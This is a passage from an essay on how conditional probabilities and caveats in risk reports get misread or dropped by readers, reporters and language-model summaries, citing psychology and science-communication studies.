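The fourth column is the chance that the assumption is false multiplied by the difference between the third column and 1.8%. The engineers are four times as likely to be wrong about the rainfall as about the gates, but the gates matter about ten times as much. They should include the gates in the calculation and can treat the survey as background knowledge. The engineers know so little about the rainfall that it needs more research before anyone relies on its small effect.

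American nuclear regulators' test for a key assumption covers only part of this, because it doesn't require a probability for the alternative.

The method also conflicts with EFSA's ban on hinting at probabilities, which rules out calling an assumption's chance of failing "low" without defining the word numerically. Rough ratings are good enough for a team deciding what to investigate next, but readers of a published report will interpret "low" in different ways, so EFSA's demand for at least a range makes more sense there.

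Risk scientists have mostly argued on principle for rating the knowledge behind a probability. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus in the field that a probability with such a rating is more informative, trustworthy and justifiable than one with other statements of uncertainty. But they also say that the best way to communicate risk is still an open question, and that someone should test whether their proposed report card for AI systems helps readers.

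### What readers make of "if"

EFSA held focus groups in 2016 and ran an online survey in several languages in 2017. Participants gave their views on messages containing four of the eight kinds of expression. Hart and colleagues call the results useful but warn that both studies had limitations in design and execution, and they describe the subject as under-researched. The studies examined how people understood such messages and which ones they preferred, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether people would keep a condition when repeating a number.

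In a direct test, researchers would give two groups the engineers' report on the dam, with the condition beside the 2% for one group and in a footnote for the other. A week later, they would ask everyone how likely the dam was to fail. Each experiment described here covers part of this test.

Psychologists have studied how people understand a condition that is explicitly stated. In *Conditionals and conditional probability* (2003), Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over ran three experiments in which people saw how many cases of each kind there were and judged how likely an "if" statement was to be true. About half answered with the conditional probability, and most of the others gave the probability that both parts of the statement were true. In the first example, 300 of the 1,000 dams keep their reservoirs full, and 6 of those 300 fail. Asked how likely it is that a dam fails if its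 reservoir stays full, the first group would say 2% (6 of 300) and the second 0.6% (6 of 1,000).

When readers start from the number, the same misunderstanding makes the danger seem greater. Someone who takes the engineers' 2% as the chance that the policy continues *and* the dam fails, and who also reads that the policy is 30% likely to continue, will conclude that the dam has a 6.7% chance of failing with a full reservoir (0.02 / 0.30).

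Practice seems to help, though a newspaper reader gets only one attempt. In *How People Interpret Conditionals*, Fugard, Pfeifer and colleagues (2011) gave 71 questions about dice to 66 people in one experiment and 65 in another. The share who answered with the conditional probability rose from around 40% at the start to nearly 80% by the end, and most of those who changed had begun by giving the probability that both parts were true. These results are direct evidence of how people read a stated condition, although cards and dice are simpler than dams. They don't show what happens after someone leaves out the condition.

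Supposing something can also make it seem more likely. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined an outcome and then judged its probability. Before the 1976 American presidential election, for example, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning gave him a better chance than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Koehler argued that any task that requires people to treat a claim as true raises their confidence in it, because they then interpret evidence in light of the claim and stop looking for alternatives.

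If this applies to risk reports, a reader who spends an hour with a study based on RCP8.5 may come away thinking high emissions are more likely, even if the study contains no such claim. This is only an analogy, since people in these experiments usually had to imagine the scenario themselves. The analogy may be closer for forecasters, because surveys explicitly ask them to suppose that advanced AI exists. Koehler's review also reports that people became less overconfident when they had to consider how the opposite might happen, and a report with several scenarios might have a similar effect.

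### Caveats in the news and in machine summaries

Reporters can repeat only the conditions they know about. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomized trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices, and the 2,257 news stories that followed. For some of the press releases, the researchers proposed a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. News stories included such a caveat 15% of the time when the researchers had proposed one and 10% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

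But press offices could reject the sentence or write their own. Among stories based on the press releases as published, 20% included a caveat when the release had one, and almost none did when it lacked one. This second comparison is not randomized, and more careful press offices may attract more careful reporters. Still, it suggests that reporters almost never add a caveat missing from the press release and usually leave out one that is there.

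The trial found no sign that caveats reduce news coverage, which press officers may fear. News outlets covered 53% of the press releases for which the researchers had proposed a caveat and 56% of the others. In four experiments reported in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019), Lewis Bott and colleagues found that caveats such as a call for further research made stories seem more cautious to readers but no less interesting.

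Both studies are about caveats in general. A caveat such as "This study cannot show cause and effect" is a reason to trust a result less, whereas a condition such as "if the policy continues" is part of what the result means. A reader could become suitably cautious about the 2% and still mistake it for the dam's overall chance of failing. The trial is closer to the problem of dropped conditions because it tracked particular sentences from one text to the next.

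Many readers now get research from a chatbot's summary. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, for instance when a treatment that "was effective" in the patients studied became one that "is effective". This directly tests whether summaries drop one kind of condition, the limit of a finding to the people studied.

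Most of the models broadened the conclusions even when asked to be accurate, and three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in machine summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same kind of research. For example, if 10% of the human summaries had been too broad, about 35% of the machine summaries would have been.

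The models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now have successors, so these rates don't describe the chatbots people use today. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so there is little reason to assume the problem disappeared as models became more capable.
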